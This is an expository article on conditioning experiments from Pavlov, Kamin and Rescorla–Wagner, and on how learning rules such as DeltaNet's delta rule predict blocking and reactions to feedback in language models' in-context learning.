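# Conditioning experiments as tests of in-context learning and predictors of how models react to feedback

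## Conditioning experiments and in-context learning

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change within a conversation because each prediction depends on the prompt, the text the model has just processed. Such a change is called in-context learning.

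Psychologists have studied a comparable kind of learning in animals for more than a century. In a conditioning experiment, the experimenter presents an animal with a cue, such as a sound, followed by an outcome, such as food, and measures how strongly the animal comes to expect the outcome when the cue appears. Some of these experiments can distinguish learners that respond to surprise from those that only register which things occur together. Researchers have begun to run the same designs on neural networks, and the results bear on how a language model will react to the feedback people put in its prompt.

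### Learning from a prompt

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give a standard example of in-context learning in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. The prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye", and a capable model supplies the French word. But the model saw plenty of French in training, so the two pairs may only indicate which task to do. Lampinen and colleagues note that models sometimes do well even when the answers in the examples are random.

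A cleaner test uses arbitrary pairs, as in the prompt "lamp 7, river 2, spoon 4, river", which the model has to continue. No fact about rivers makes 2 the right continuation, so a model that reliably answers 2, and still answers correctly when the experimenter shuffles the numbers, is using the prompt. In conditioning terms, each word is a cue, each number is an outcome, and each pair is one trial.

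Training changes a network's weights slowly, through many small adjustments, and every later user gets the same resulting weights. In-context learning can happen after one example. It exists only in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation without the examples. Lampinen and colleagues describe the two as nested loops, in which a slow outer loop of training produces a network that can adapt quickly in an inner loop, within one document.

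They also argue for defining in-context learning broadly, as any use of earlier text to improve later predictions. The earlier text can be instructions, explanations of an answer or a request to play a role. By this definition, a model can learn in context from a user's complaint halfway through a conversation, just as it can from a list of word pairs.

### Pavlov's procedure

In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov described the experiments that gave conditioning its name. A small operation on each dog moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the cheek or chin, where the experimenter could measure the saliva in drops. The experimenter sat in a separate compartment because even his breathing and blinking affected the dog.

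Dogs salivate within a second or two of getting food in their mouths, which is an unlearned reflex. The ticking of a metronome has no such effect on an untrained dog. Pavlov's laboratory started a metronome and gave a dog food immediately afterwards. After several repetitions, the ticking alone made the dog salivate. In one demonstration, saliva began to flow after nine seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops within forty-five seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where the food usually appeared and licked its lips.

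Pavlov's first requirement for conditioning was "coincidence in time" between cue and outcome. The cue also had to come first. One of his colleagues put acid in a dog's mouth and followed it a few seconds later with the smell of vanillin, 427 times, and the smell never made the dog salivate. When another smell came before the acid, twenty pairings were enough. Pavlov thought that a healthy and alert animal would learn without fail if the order was right. The simplest theory to draw from this is a contiguity rule, under which every cue present with an outcome gains strength, whatever the animal already expected.

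### Kamin's blocking experiment

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (a 1967 symposium paper published as a book chapter in 1969), Leon Kamin asked what happens when a new cue is added to one that already predicts the outcome. His hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Several times a session, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the cue made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

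Rats that received eight trials of light and noise together, each followed by shock, learned to fear the light. When Kamin tested them with the light alone, their median ratio was .05. Other rats first received sixteen trials of noise and shock, then the same eight trials. Their ratio for the light was .45, about the same as the .44 of rats that had never met the light before the test.

Eight pairings of light with shock had therefore produced strong fear of the light in rats with no earlier training, and almost none in rats that had already learned that the noise predicted shock. The timing and number of pairings were the same for both groups, so contiguity, or closeness in time, cannot explain the difference. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit the experiment with ruling out the idea that contiguity is enough for learning. In this effect,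 called blocking, an animal learns little about a cue because another cue presented with it already predicts the outcome.

The rats did notice the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess that the noise held their attention and they missed it. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last trial with noise alone to .15 on the first trial with the light added, so the light had disturbed them. They also learned a little about it. In a more sensitive test, Kamin paired the light alone with shock for four further trials, and rats with eight earlier light-and-noise trials averaged .28, against .38 for rats with none. Rats with only one earlier light-and-noise trial also averaged .28, so whatever the rats learned about the light, they learned on the first trial. Kamin could not rule out that a perceptual filter shut out the light after that.

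Changing the shock restored learning about the light. When Kamin raised the current from 1 to 4 milliamperes as he added the light to the noise, the ratio for the light fell to .14. Strong shock alone did not explain this, because rats that had received 4 milliamperes from the start still showed blocking, with a ratio of .36. Kamin proposed that an outcome provokes the "mental work" of learning only if it surprises the animal.

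One group of researchers questioned how robust blocking is after fifteen failed attempts to reproduce it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes the failures to method, including how salient the cues were and how independent they were of each other. The group stands by its results. Kamin thought that his symmetrical result, in which either cue could block the other, probably depended on using cues between which learning did not transfer. If a language model does not show blocking, it is worth checking whether learning transfers between the cues before drawing conclusions about the model.

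### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into a formula. Their summary, which Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, quote, was that "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". The rule reads:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, meaning how strongly the learner expects the outcome when it meets that cue, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ is the outcome that occurred, with 0 for no outcome, and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. The difference in the bracket is the prediction error. The product of α, for the cue, and β, for the outcome, is the learning rate, which sets how much of the error the learner corrects on each trial.

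With a single cue, a learning rate of 0.3 and an outcome of 1 on every trial, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Change (0.3 × error) | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

The outcome is the same on every trial, but each trial produces less learning than the one before. After n trials the strength is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 1 without reaching it.

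Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a description of software for simulating conditioning, identify the rule's innovation as summing the strengths of all the cues present, which makes no difference when there is only one cue. Older formulas also had learning slow down as strength approached a limit, but they compared the outcome with each cue's strength separately. Psychologists often call the error calculated from the sum a "common error term", as in the title of *How common is a common error term?* When a noise already predicts the shock, almost no error is left for the noise and light to share, so the light gains little strength, as Kamin found.

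Summing the strengths of cues can also weaken a cue whose outcome hasn't changed. If two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual outcome of 1, the learner expects 2. The error is −1, so at a learning rate of 0.3 each cue's strength drops to 0.7. Rescorla found this kind of decline in animals, and *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* uses it to argue that unexpected reinforcement, rather than reinforcement as such, drives learning.

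The rule has well-known gaps. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that it does not represent time within a trial, and that it does not explain why an animal learns more slowly about a cue it has often encountered without any outcome. The rule also gives associative strength no clear meaning apart from the animal's response. It remains the standard baseline because it is simple and makes definite predictions.

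### Behaviour and internal computation

Calling a language model a prediction-error learner can be a claim about its behaviour, that its responses change as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. It can also be a claim about its mechanism, that a computation inside the network subtracts an expectation from an outcome and uses the difference to update something. People often confuse the two, but evidence for the claim about behaviour is not yet evidence for the claim about mechanism.

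Suppose a learner keeps a running total of outcomes and divides it by the number of trials plus one to get its expectation. If the outcome is always 1, its expectation goes 0.5, 0.667, 0.75. The gains shrink, much as they do in the table, yet the learner never computes an error. Now suppose a second learner starts at 0 and closes half of the gap between expectation and outcome on the first trial, a third of it on the second and a quarter on the third. It computes an error each time but reaches the same numbers, so a record of responses to these trials could not tell the two learners apart.

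Barto and colleagues observe that Bayesian learning, in its general form, also needs no prediction error. It weighs the evidence for every possible explanation, and surprise is calculated after the update. They add that error correction can approximate Bayesian learning and in some cases reproduce it exactly.

Neuroscientists needed separate evidence to settle what happens inside an animal. In the mid-1990s, as Dudhabhate and Costa recount, recordings from macaques showed that between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons sampled fired more after an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a reward came as expected. Later experimenters used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. This evidence supports an internal error signal much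 more strongly than blocking alone could. However, some dopamine activity does not fit such a signal, such as the rise as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects.

Researchers can inspect part of the mechanism in artificial networks. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that DeltaNet, a type of network layer, updates its memory by a formula that matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term, including the prediction error. Softmax attention, the standard transformer operation, keeps all past tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and retrieves a weighted average of them. Its formula has no error term, but training could still lead a deep stack of these layers to compute an error across several of them. Qiao's experiments used small networks of one or two layers, so large pretrained models need separate tests.

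*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) reports that large models tend to amplify the parts of a prompt that are more surprising to them. It compares this to how animals learn more from unexpected events, but calls the two processes fundamentally different. The similarity is in behaviour, and it would hold just as well for a model with no internal error signal.

### Feedback as an outcome

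For someone who gives a model feedback, the model's behaviour usually matters more than the mechanism behind it. If a model's reactions follow the delta rule, the general form of the Rescorla–Wagner update, the effect of feedback depends on what the model expected beforehand, so the same words can have a large effect in one conversation and almost none in another. Under a contiguity rule, every repetition would add to the effect, whatever the model expected. The mechanism becomes important when someone wants to extend a result to untested conditions. The cases below show what the delta rule implies if a model's expectation is taken to be the probability it gives to an outcome or its estimate of a score.

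A user asks a model to convert a meeting time to Tokyo time, the model answers 9 p.m., and the user replies that the right answer is 10 p.m. The correction corresponds to the outcome in a conditioning experiment. If the model had given 10 p.m. a probability of 0.45, the prediction error is 0.55. If it had been nearly certain of 9 p.m., the error is close to 1, and the correction should change its next conversion more.

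Rewards work the same way. Suppose a prompt lists choices with their scores, and the left-hand option has earned 10 points so often that the model's estimate of its score is 10. Another score of 10 should not change the estimate. A score of 2 gives an error of −8, so at a learning rate of 0.3 the estimate falls to 7.6.

A demonstration shows a model how to do a task. For example, a prompt might contain labelled film reviews, including "a delight from start to finish" and "dull and lifeless", both marked "positive". The model would already predict the first label, so it should learn little from it. The second contradicts what the model learned in training, so under the delta rule this wrong label should have a larger effect on how the model labels the next negative review.

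## Learning rules that the experiments can tell apart

The delta rule is one way a model might learn from a corrected time, a score or a wrong label. Other rules predict different reactions to the same feedback, and a conditioning experiment is useful when those predictions differ. The main difference between the rules is what the learner keeps from earlier trials.

In the formulas below, x is a list with a 1 for each cue present on a trial and a 0 for each cue absent. V is the matching list of associative strengths, and λ is the outcome, as before. The product xV is the sum of the strengths of the cues present, which is the learner's expectation.

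### Contiguity and the delta rule

A contiguity learner adds the outcome to the strength of every cue present:

V ← V + xλ

This learner stores one number, a strength, for each cue. Ten pairings with an outcome of 1 give a strength of 10, and the tenth pairing adds as much as the first. A trial without the outcome adds zero, so the learner cannot unlearn anything.

Decay changes the rule to V ← γV + xλ, where γ is slightly below 1. Every strength, including those of absent cues, now shrinks on every trial. At γ = 0.98, an association that gets no further support loses half its strength in about 34 trials. This forgetting happens whether or not the learner's expectations were right.

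The delta rule replaces the outcome with the prediction error:

V ← V + ηx(λ − xV)

Here η is the learning rate, the product αβ in the Rescorla–Wagner formula. The learner still stores only one number per cue, so it has no record of how many trials produced that number or which cues appeared together.

### Batch estimators

A batch estimator looks for the strengths that best fit all the trials at once. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, chooses V to minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty c times the sum of the squared strengths. The penalty keeps the strengths small when there is little evidence. If X stacks the cue lists of all trials and Y stacks their outcomes, the solution is:

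V = (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹XᵀY

XᵀY holds the total outcome that accompanied each cue, which is what a contiguity learner stores. I is the identity matrix, and XᵀX counts the trials on which each pair of cues appeared together. A learner that uses these counts can work out how to divide credit between cues that shared trials.

The Kalman filter reaches the same answer one trial at a time. It is the Bayesian form of the method, and stores a table P of its uncertainty about the strengths alongside the strengths themselves. With σ² for the noise in the outcomes, each trial brings three calculations:

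K = Pxᵀ / (xPxᵀ + σ²)

V ← V + K(λ − xV)

P ← P − KxP

The middle line resembles the delta rule, but K gives every cue its own learning rate, including absent cues. Suppose two cues each start with an uncertainty of 1, the noise is 1, and the learner sees the cues together once. The entry of P that links them becomes −1/3, because if one cue is responsible for the outcome, the other probably is not. On a later trial with the first cue alone, an error of 1 raises its strength by 0.4 and lowers the absent cue's strength by 0.2. A delta learner that represents the two cues separately would not change the absent cue's strength.

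Ridge regression and the Kalman filter, with a single cue and c = 1, are the two learners from the previous section that gave the same responses, although only the filter computed an error. The filter can allow for strengths that drift over time by adding a little uncertainty before each trial. It then gives recent trials more weight than old ones and no longer matches ordinary ridge regression.

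### Retrieval by softmax attention

Softmax attention keeps every trial and combines them only when a question arrives. The layer represents the question as a list of numbers called a query, and each stored token as a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which carries the content. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, gives the standard formula, which for one query q amounts to:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

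The dot product q·kᵢ measures how well the query matches key i, and d is the number of entries in each key. The exponential exaggerates differences between matches, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. In the prompt "lamp 7, river 2, spoon 4, river", suppose the scaled match is 3 for the earlier "river" and 0 for the other two words. The value stored with "river" then gets 91 per cent of the weight.

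This process adds each new trial to a memory that grows with the prompt. A new trial can reduce the weight given to earlier trials but can't revise them.

### Pearce–Hall learning

John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that an animal learns faster about a cue whose outcomes have recently surprised it. A cue's associability is their term for how readily the animal learns about it. In their original rule, the change in the association's strength is the product of the cue's salience, its associability and the size of the outcome. Learning stops because associability falls to zero once the outcome is no longer surprising.

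Later researchers combined this idea with the delta rule. In a simple hybrid, the learner multiplies the usual update by the cue's associability, then moves the associability towards the absolute size of the latest error. This explains why an animal is slow to learn about a cue it has repeatedly met without any outcome, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain. Those earlier encounters involve no surprise, so the cue's associability falls.

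The table shows the response to a single cue after two trials, only one of which includes the outcome. The decay factor is 0.9, the learning rate 0.3 and the ridge penalty 1. Associability starts at 1 and moves halfway towards the latest error.

| Rule | What the learner stores | Outcome on trial 1 only | Outcome on trial 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | One strength per cue | 1 | 1 |
| Contiguity with decay | One strength per cue | 0.90 | 1 |
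| Delta rule | One strength per cue | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Ridge regression or fixed-strength Kalman filter | Strengths or totals, and how cues relate | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Softmax attention, without position information | Every trial | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearce–Hall hybrid | Strength and recent surprise per cue | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The delta rule favours the more recent trial. The hybrid favours the earlier one here, because an uneventful first trial lowers the cue's associability. Three of the rules ignore order. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) points out that the best possible Bayesian predictor also ignores order when the examples are independent draws from one task. Shuffling a prompt therefore gives some evidence about the rule, but it cannot separate ridge regression from simple averaging. The test is also harder to interpret in a real transformer,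 which usually has information about each token's position.

### Attention layers as conditioning models

Qiao connects these rules to network layers in *Attention as Conditioning*. The starting point is linear attention, which also turns each token into a query, a key and a value, but writes every key and value into one matrix S instead of keeping the tokens. Its basic form, leaving out a fixed function that the layer applies to keys and queries, is:

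S ← S + kᵀv, and the output for a query q is qS

If every cue had its own position in the key, each row of S would hold the strengths of one cue's links to the parts of the outcome. The key therefore corresponds to the cue, the value to the outcome, and S to the associative strengths. Writing a key-value pair into S corresponds to a training trial, and reading S with a query corresponds to a test.

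DeltaNet uses a different write rule:

S ← S + βkᵀ(v − kS)

Before writing, the layer computes kS, the value that S already predicts for this key. It subtracts this prediction from the incoming value v and writes a fraction β of the difference. Replacing k with x, v with λ, S with V and β with the learning rate gives exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Engineers had published the same formula in 1960 as the Widrow–Hoff rule, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the link to conditioning in 1981.

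DeltaNet and the Rescorla-Wagner model share an update rule but differ in other ways. Rescorla and Wagner fixed the learning rate for a given cue and outcome, while DeltaNet computes its learning rate, β, from each token. A network can also learn queries that differ from its keys, so it may store a cue in one form and look it up in another. Standard conditioning models have no equivalent of this separation between queries and keys.

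Basic linear attention is exactly the contiguity rule, and adding a constant decay factor, as in the RetNet architecture, makes it exactly contiguity with forgetting.

Gated DeltaNet matches Rescorla–Wagner only when its gate stays at 1. The layer multiplies the whole memory by this gate, a value between 0 and 1, before it computes the error. At a gate of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.3, the strength of a cue that always precedes an outcome of 1 settles at 0.81, so some error remains on every trial. Titans, a design that carries momentum from one update to the next, reduces to the delta rule only if its memory is a single matrix and both momentum and forgetting are zero.

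Softmax attention is not in Qiao's list because it has no fixed-size memory for a write rule to change. A batch estimator can be a single layer, as in MesaNet, which solves the ridge regression problem exactly at every token. Some theorists group MesaNet with DeltaNet because both reduce the same squared error. Qiao objects to treating the two as one kind of learner because they behave differently when a cue's former partner is trained alone, as the Kalman example above suggests.

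A fixed-size memory can also hold only a limited number of pairs. If the keys are random lists of d numbers and a contiguity memory stores n pairs, the other pairs add an average squared error of (n − 1)/d when one is recalled. In Qiao's simulations with d = 256, such a memory held 33 pairs when it had to reproduce every outcome closely, and 996 when it only had to pick the right outcome from the stored set. An experimenter who stores too many pairs could therefore mistake the errors they cause for a property of the learning rule.

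### Qiao's trained networks

An exact match between formulas doesn't guarantee matching behaviour in a trained network, because training determines the keys, values and learning rates. Qiao therefore ran the formulas alone on chosen vectors, then tested small trained networks.

The networks had one or two layers, each with four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), and used internal vectors of 128 numbers. Most had no feed-forward blocks, the other main component of a transformer, so attention did all the computation. Qiao trained otherwise similar networks with different attention rules, usually three networks per rule, each from a different random starting point.

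The input was a series of vectors, not words. Each training sequence contained 4 to 16 random pairs of cue and outcome, followed by cues whose outcomes the network had to supply. Training ran for 6,000 to 10,000 steps and never included a conditioning experiment. Any blocking or extinction in the later tests therefore comes from the attention rule and a general tendency to recall pairs, not from training on those designs. Training sequences had at most 20 positions, so the tests had to fit within that limit.

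Training also changed the geometry that the formulas assume. Qiao gave the cues no features in common, but the trained DeltaNet layers produced keys with a cosine similarity of about 0.22, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. The key for a compound was close to the sum of its parts' keys (0.85). Qiao therefore uses the formulas to predict the direction and ranking of effects in trained networks, not their exact size.

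### Pearce–Hall attention

Qiao also used the comparison to design a new layer, PH-attention. It adds to DeltaNet a second memory that records how large the recent errors have been for each feature of the keys. The layer multiplies its learning rate by a factor that depends on this record. Training sets the strength and sign of the dependence, so it can turn the mechanism off if it doesn't help. In a check with hand-set values, the layer learned 1.75 times as fast about a cue with changing outcomes as about an equally familiar cue with stable ones, while DeltaNet learned about both at exactly the same rate.

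The main test mixed two kinds of cue. Half had a new outcome on every trial, so the latest outcome was the best predictor. The other half had a fixed outcome with random noise added, so averaging over trials worked better. At a noise level of 0.35, PH-attention scored 0.755 and DeltaNet 0.759, a difference well within the uncertainty. A version in which Qiao specified which cues were stable beat DeltaNet by 0.072, which shows that separate learning rates can improve scores on this task.

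Noise also produces surprises, so the size of an error doesn't show whether the world has changed or the observation was poor. After training, the recorded surprise for the two kinds of cue differed by at most 1.3 per cent.

Qiao then cut the noise to 0.10 and made the record of past errors change more slowly. PH-attention now beat DeltaNet in all ten paired runs, by an average of 0.0033, about a seventh of the 0.0232 gain available to a network given information about which cues were stable. This advantage is consistent but very small, and gives little reason to expect that ordinary training would produce a Pearce–Hall rule in a language model. In a separate task where all associations were stable, the networks learned a slight tendency to update more slowly on cues with larger errors, the opposite of a Pearce–Hall rule.

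### Gradient descent across layers

The argument that a deep stack of attention layers could compute errors begins with gradient descent, which fits a set of weights by repeatedly moving them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Starting from weights of zero, one step of size η on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) gives:

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Basic linear attention computes the same sum if the inputs are its keys, the answers are its values and the new input is its query. A learner that predicts zero makes an error equal to the outcome, so this first step looks like the contiguity rule.

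If the first layer also computes a prediction for each example in the prompt, the network can subtract that prediction from the example's answer and pass the error to the second layer. The second layer then adds up errors instead of answers. With two examples that both have input 1 and answer 1, and a step size of 0.25, successive layers would predict 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for a new input of 1.

DeltaNet takes one step per trial and never returns to earlier trials. A deep transformer that implements gradient descent takes one step per layer and can use all the examples at each step, so with enough layers it approaches the least-squares fit, a batch estimate. Evidence that a transformer implements gradient descent therefore doesn't show that it will behave like a Rescorla–Wagner learner. However, each token in a language model can draw only on earlier text, so the errors at the first examples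 rest on less evidence than those at the last, and order may still matter.

Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to learn simple functions from examples in the prompt. As Ott recounts, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) showed that transformers trained on linear regression gave answers close to those of gradient descent and ridge regression, and von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found approximate gradient descent in trained networks. Ahn and colleagues (2023) proved that the best one-layer linear transformer takes a single step of preconditioned gradient descent, which moves further in some directions than in others to suit the training data. *When Context Sticks* (2026), a study of interference between examples in a prompt, reports that Dai and colleagues extended the gradient descent account to pretrained GPT-style models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

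Most of this early work relied on artificial regression tasks, and the proofs often replaced softmax with linear attention. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) describes newer work in which softmax attention learned to approximate a corrected form of gradient descent when trained from random initial weights. It also describes evidence for Newton-type methods, which use the curvature of the error to converge in fewer steps. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) summarises earlier findings that trained networks can resemble least squares, ridge regression or Bayesian estimation, depending on the model and the data.

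*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the variety of strategies. The researchers trained transformers on mixtures of related tasks, such as guessing the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. Networks trained on few different tasks treated every new prompt as if it came from one of them, while networks trained on many used a more general strategy, which in linear regression meant ridge regression. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks first learned the general strategy, then switched to relying on memorised tasks as training continued. A formula with three adjustable values predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their weights.

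A model that recognises a familiar task, such as translation into French from the pair "hello" and "bonjour", may change its answers abruptly after one or two examples, without gradually adjusting associative strengths. *When Context Sticks* cites suggestive evidence from larger language models. In a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which are attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. A batch or Bayesian estimator is therefore a better first guess than the delta rule for a softmax transformer, although most of the support comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

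### Released models with delta-rule layers

Some large language models contain an explicit delta rule. Softmax attention needs more memory as the prompt gets longer, so developers have replaced many softmax layers with linear attention layers. They keep some softmax layers for exact recall, and the result is called a hybrid model.

*Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of standard attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5, keeps this design. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), on a speech system built from one version of Qwen3.5, describes 40 layers in the same proportion, or 30 delta-rule layers and 10 full-attention layers.

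Moonshot, another Chinese developer, introduced Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* in October 2025. It adds a finer-grained gate to Gated DeltaNet, so the layer can control more precisely what it forgets. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the much larger Kimi K3 of July 2026 essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps those 69 layers and changes the other 24, which now select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Other developers have also adopted the design. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, GLM-5.3-Flash has Kimi-type layers in 34 of its 45 positions.

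All of these layers have forgetting gates, so they match Rescorla–Wagner only in the restricted sense. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) moves further from the rule by separating how a layer erases an old association from how it writes a new one. If the two have different strengths, the change is no longer a simple multiple of the prediction error. Linear layers also need not contain an error term. Qiao notes that MiniMax-01, for example, uses a gated contiguity rule. Two hybrids with similar overall designs may therefore handle a correction differently.

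The softmax layers may also hide what the delta-rule layers do. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced retrieval in hybrid models and found that linear attention helped build the query, while softmax attention looked up the answer. A hybrid could overwrite an old association in one layer and still retrieve the original token in another. Qiao expects that hybrids may recover old associations this way, but has tested only the small networks.

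## Blocking, overshadowing and backward blocking

Suppose someone eats prawns and mango at the same meal and falls ill. Either food could be to blame, or both. The mango looks less suspicious if prawns alone have made this person ill before, or if they do so a week later. Conditioning researchers have a standard experiment for each situation, and the learning rules in the previous section lead to different conclusions about the mango.

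### Designs and control groups

In the table, A and B are the two cues, AB is the compound, and C is an unrelated cue. An arrow means that the outcome follows.

| Design | Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward blocking | Blocked | A → outcome | AB → outcome | B |
| | Control | C → outcome | AB → outcome | B |
| Overshadowing | Compound | AB → outcome | None | B |
| | Control | B → outcome | None | B |
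| Backward blocking | Blocked | AB → outcome | A → outcome | B |
| | Control | AB → outcome | C → outcome | B |

A weak response to B is hard to interpret without a control group, since B may simply be a poor cue. In forward blocking, Kamin's design, the outcome follows A in the first phase for the blocked learners and C for the control learners. Both groups see the outcome equally often, so they differ only in whether A already predicts it when B first appears.

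Kamin's control rats had no first phase. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues instead trained controls with an extra cue in that phase, which they describe as the most appropriate of the common controls. With a language model, the extra cue also keeps the blocking and control prompts the same length.

A single number can express the result:

blocking index = 1 − (response to B in the blocked group ÷ response to B in the control group)

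The index is 0 if earlier training with A made no difference, and 1 if the blocked group learned nothing about B.

### Forward blocking under each rule

If each phase has eight trials and the outcome is 1, a contiguity learner adds 1 to B's strength on every compound trial, so B ends at 8 in both groups and the index is 0. Adding decay doesn't change the index, because B's strength fades equally in both groups.

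A delta-rule learner with a learning rate of 0.3 gives A a strength of 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942 by the end of the first phase. When B is added, the learner predicts 0.942 from A, so the error is 0.058 and B gains only 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.017. In the control group, neither cue predicts anything yet, so the error is 1 and B gains 0.3.

On each compound trial both cues gain 0.3 of the error, which leaves 40 per cent of it for the next trial. This happens in both groups, so B's gains in the blocked group stay at 5.8 per cent of its gains in the control group. After eight compound trials, B's strength is 0.029 in the blocked group and 0.500 in the control group. The index is 0.942, and Qiao proves the general formula:

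blocking index = 1 − (1 − learning rate)^(number of first-phase trials)

The formula does not include the number of compound trials, so a delta learner blocks just as strongly after one compound trial as after sixteen.

The forgetting gates in released delta-rule models can reduce blocking. With a gate of 0.9, Qiao's formula gives a blocking index of 0.712 after one compound trial but only 0.156 after sixteen. A's strength decays during the compound phase, which leaves more error to drive learning about B. A long compound phase could therefore hide blocking in one of these models.

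Ridge regression also blocks. With a penalty of 1, the strengths that best fit the blocked group's sixteen trials satisfy two equations:

17V_A + 8V_B = 16

8V_A + 9V_B = 8

The solution is a strength of 0.90 for A and 8/89, or 0.09, for B. In the control group, A and B have appeared only together, so each gets the same strength, 8/17, or 0.47. The index is 0.81. Ridge regression can reach this answer without computing a prediction error on any trial. A alone accounts for the outcomes well, so giving B much strength would make the fit worse. Forward blocking therefore rules out a pure contiguity rule, but it doesn't show that the learner corrects errors.

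A single softmax attention layer does not show blocking in this design. Every stored outcome is 1, so their weighted average is 1 in both groups, no matter how closely B matches each stored trial.

Psychologists have proposed other explanations for blocking in animals. Nicholas Mackintosh suggested that animals attend more to cues that have predicted outcomes well, so they pay little attention to B when it appears beside A. Fixman and colleagues simulated blocking with the Rescorla–Wagner rule and with an extended version of Mackintosh's model to compare what each contributes. Under the comparator hypothesis, the animal does learn about B but responds to it weakly because it compares B with the stronger cue A at the test.

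### Forward blocking in trained networks

Qiao then tested for blocking in the small networks trained only to recall cue-outcome pairs. Blocking was harder to measure there than in the algebra, because training rewarded the direction of the network's output vector regardless of its length. Even a weak memory of B can produce an output in the right direction, so testing B alone can make weak learning look strong.

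The summation test avoids this problem by pairing a further cue, G, with a different outcome, then presenting B and G together. If the network has learned a strong link from B to the original outcome, its output is a mixture of the two outcomes. If A has blocked B, the output is mostly G's outcome.

With four trials in each phase, the summation index was 0.259 for one-layer DeltaNet networks, 0.020 for contiguity networks and 0.006 for softmax networks, the ranking the algebra predicts. Two-layer networks gave similar averages, 0.253 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for contiguity, but the three DeltaNet networks varied so much that the true difference between DeltaNet and contiguity networks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43.

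Varying the amount of first-phase training gives more specific evidence for the delta rule. Qiao changed the number of A trials and added unrelated pairs at the start to keep the compound trials and the test at the same positions. In one-layer DeltaNet networks, one A trial produced 66 per cent as much blocking as four, and two produced 90 per cent. At the networks' average learning rate of 0.68, the formula predicts 70 and 91 per cent. In the other networks, the index changed by at most 0.015.

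The summation index is on a different scale from the index in the algebra, so 0.259 and 0.942 are not directly comparable. To measure how much training had reduced blocking, Qiao recorded what each attention head in the DeltaNet networks wrote to its memory and recalculated the standard index from those records. The formula predicted 0.956 at the heads' own learning rates, but the heads averaged 0.466.

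Most of this loss comes from the way the network represents a compound. DeltaNet rescales every key to a length of 1, so the key for AB is not the sum of the keys for A and B. If A and B are unrelated, the rescaled compound has a similarity of only 0.71 to A. A network that has learned A perfectly then predicts 0.71 of the outcome for AB, leaving an error of 0.29 that it can use to learn about B. In the example with a learning rate of 0.3, this alone lowers the index from 0.942 to 0.666. The index fell further because the trained keys for A and B overlapped and the key for the compound was not exactly their rescaled sum.

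The later parts of the network weakened the effect again. The index was 0.143 for the size of the final output and 0.083 for its direction. In one set of two-layer networks, the index was 0.365 in the last layer's heads but only 0.010 for the direction of the output. The control response in those networks was already close to its maximum, so a single test of B could hardly have revealed a difference. The summation test still showed clear blocking.

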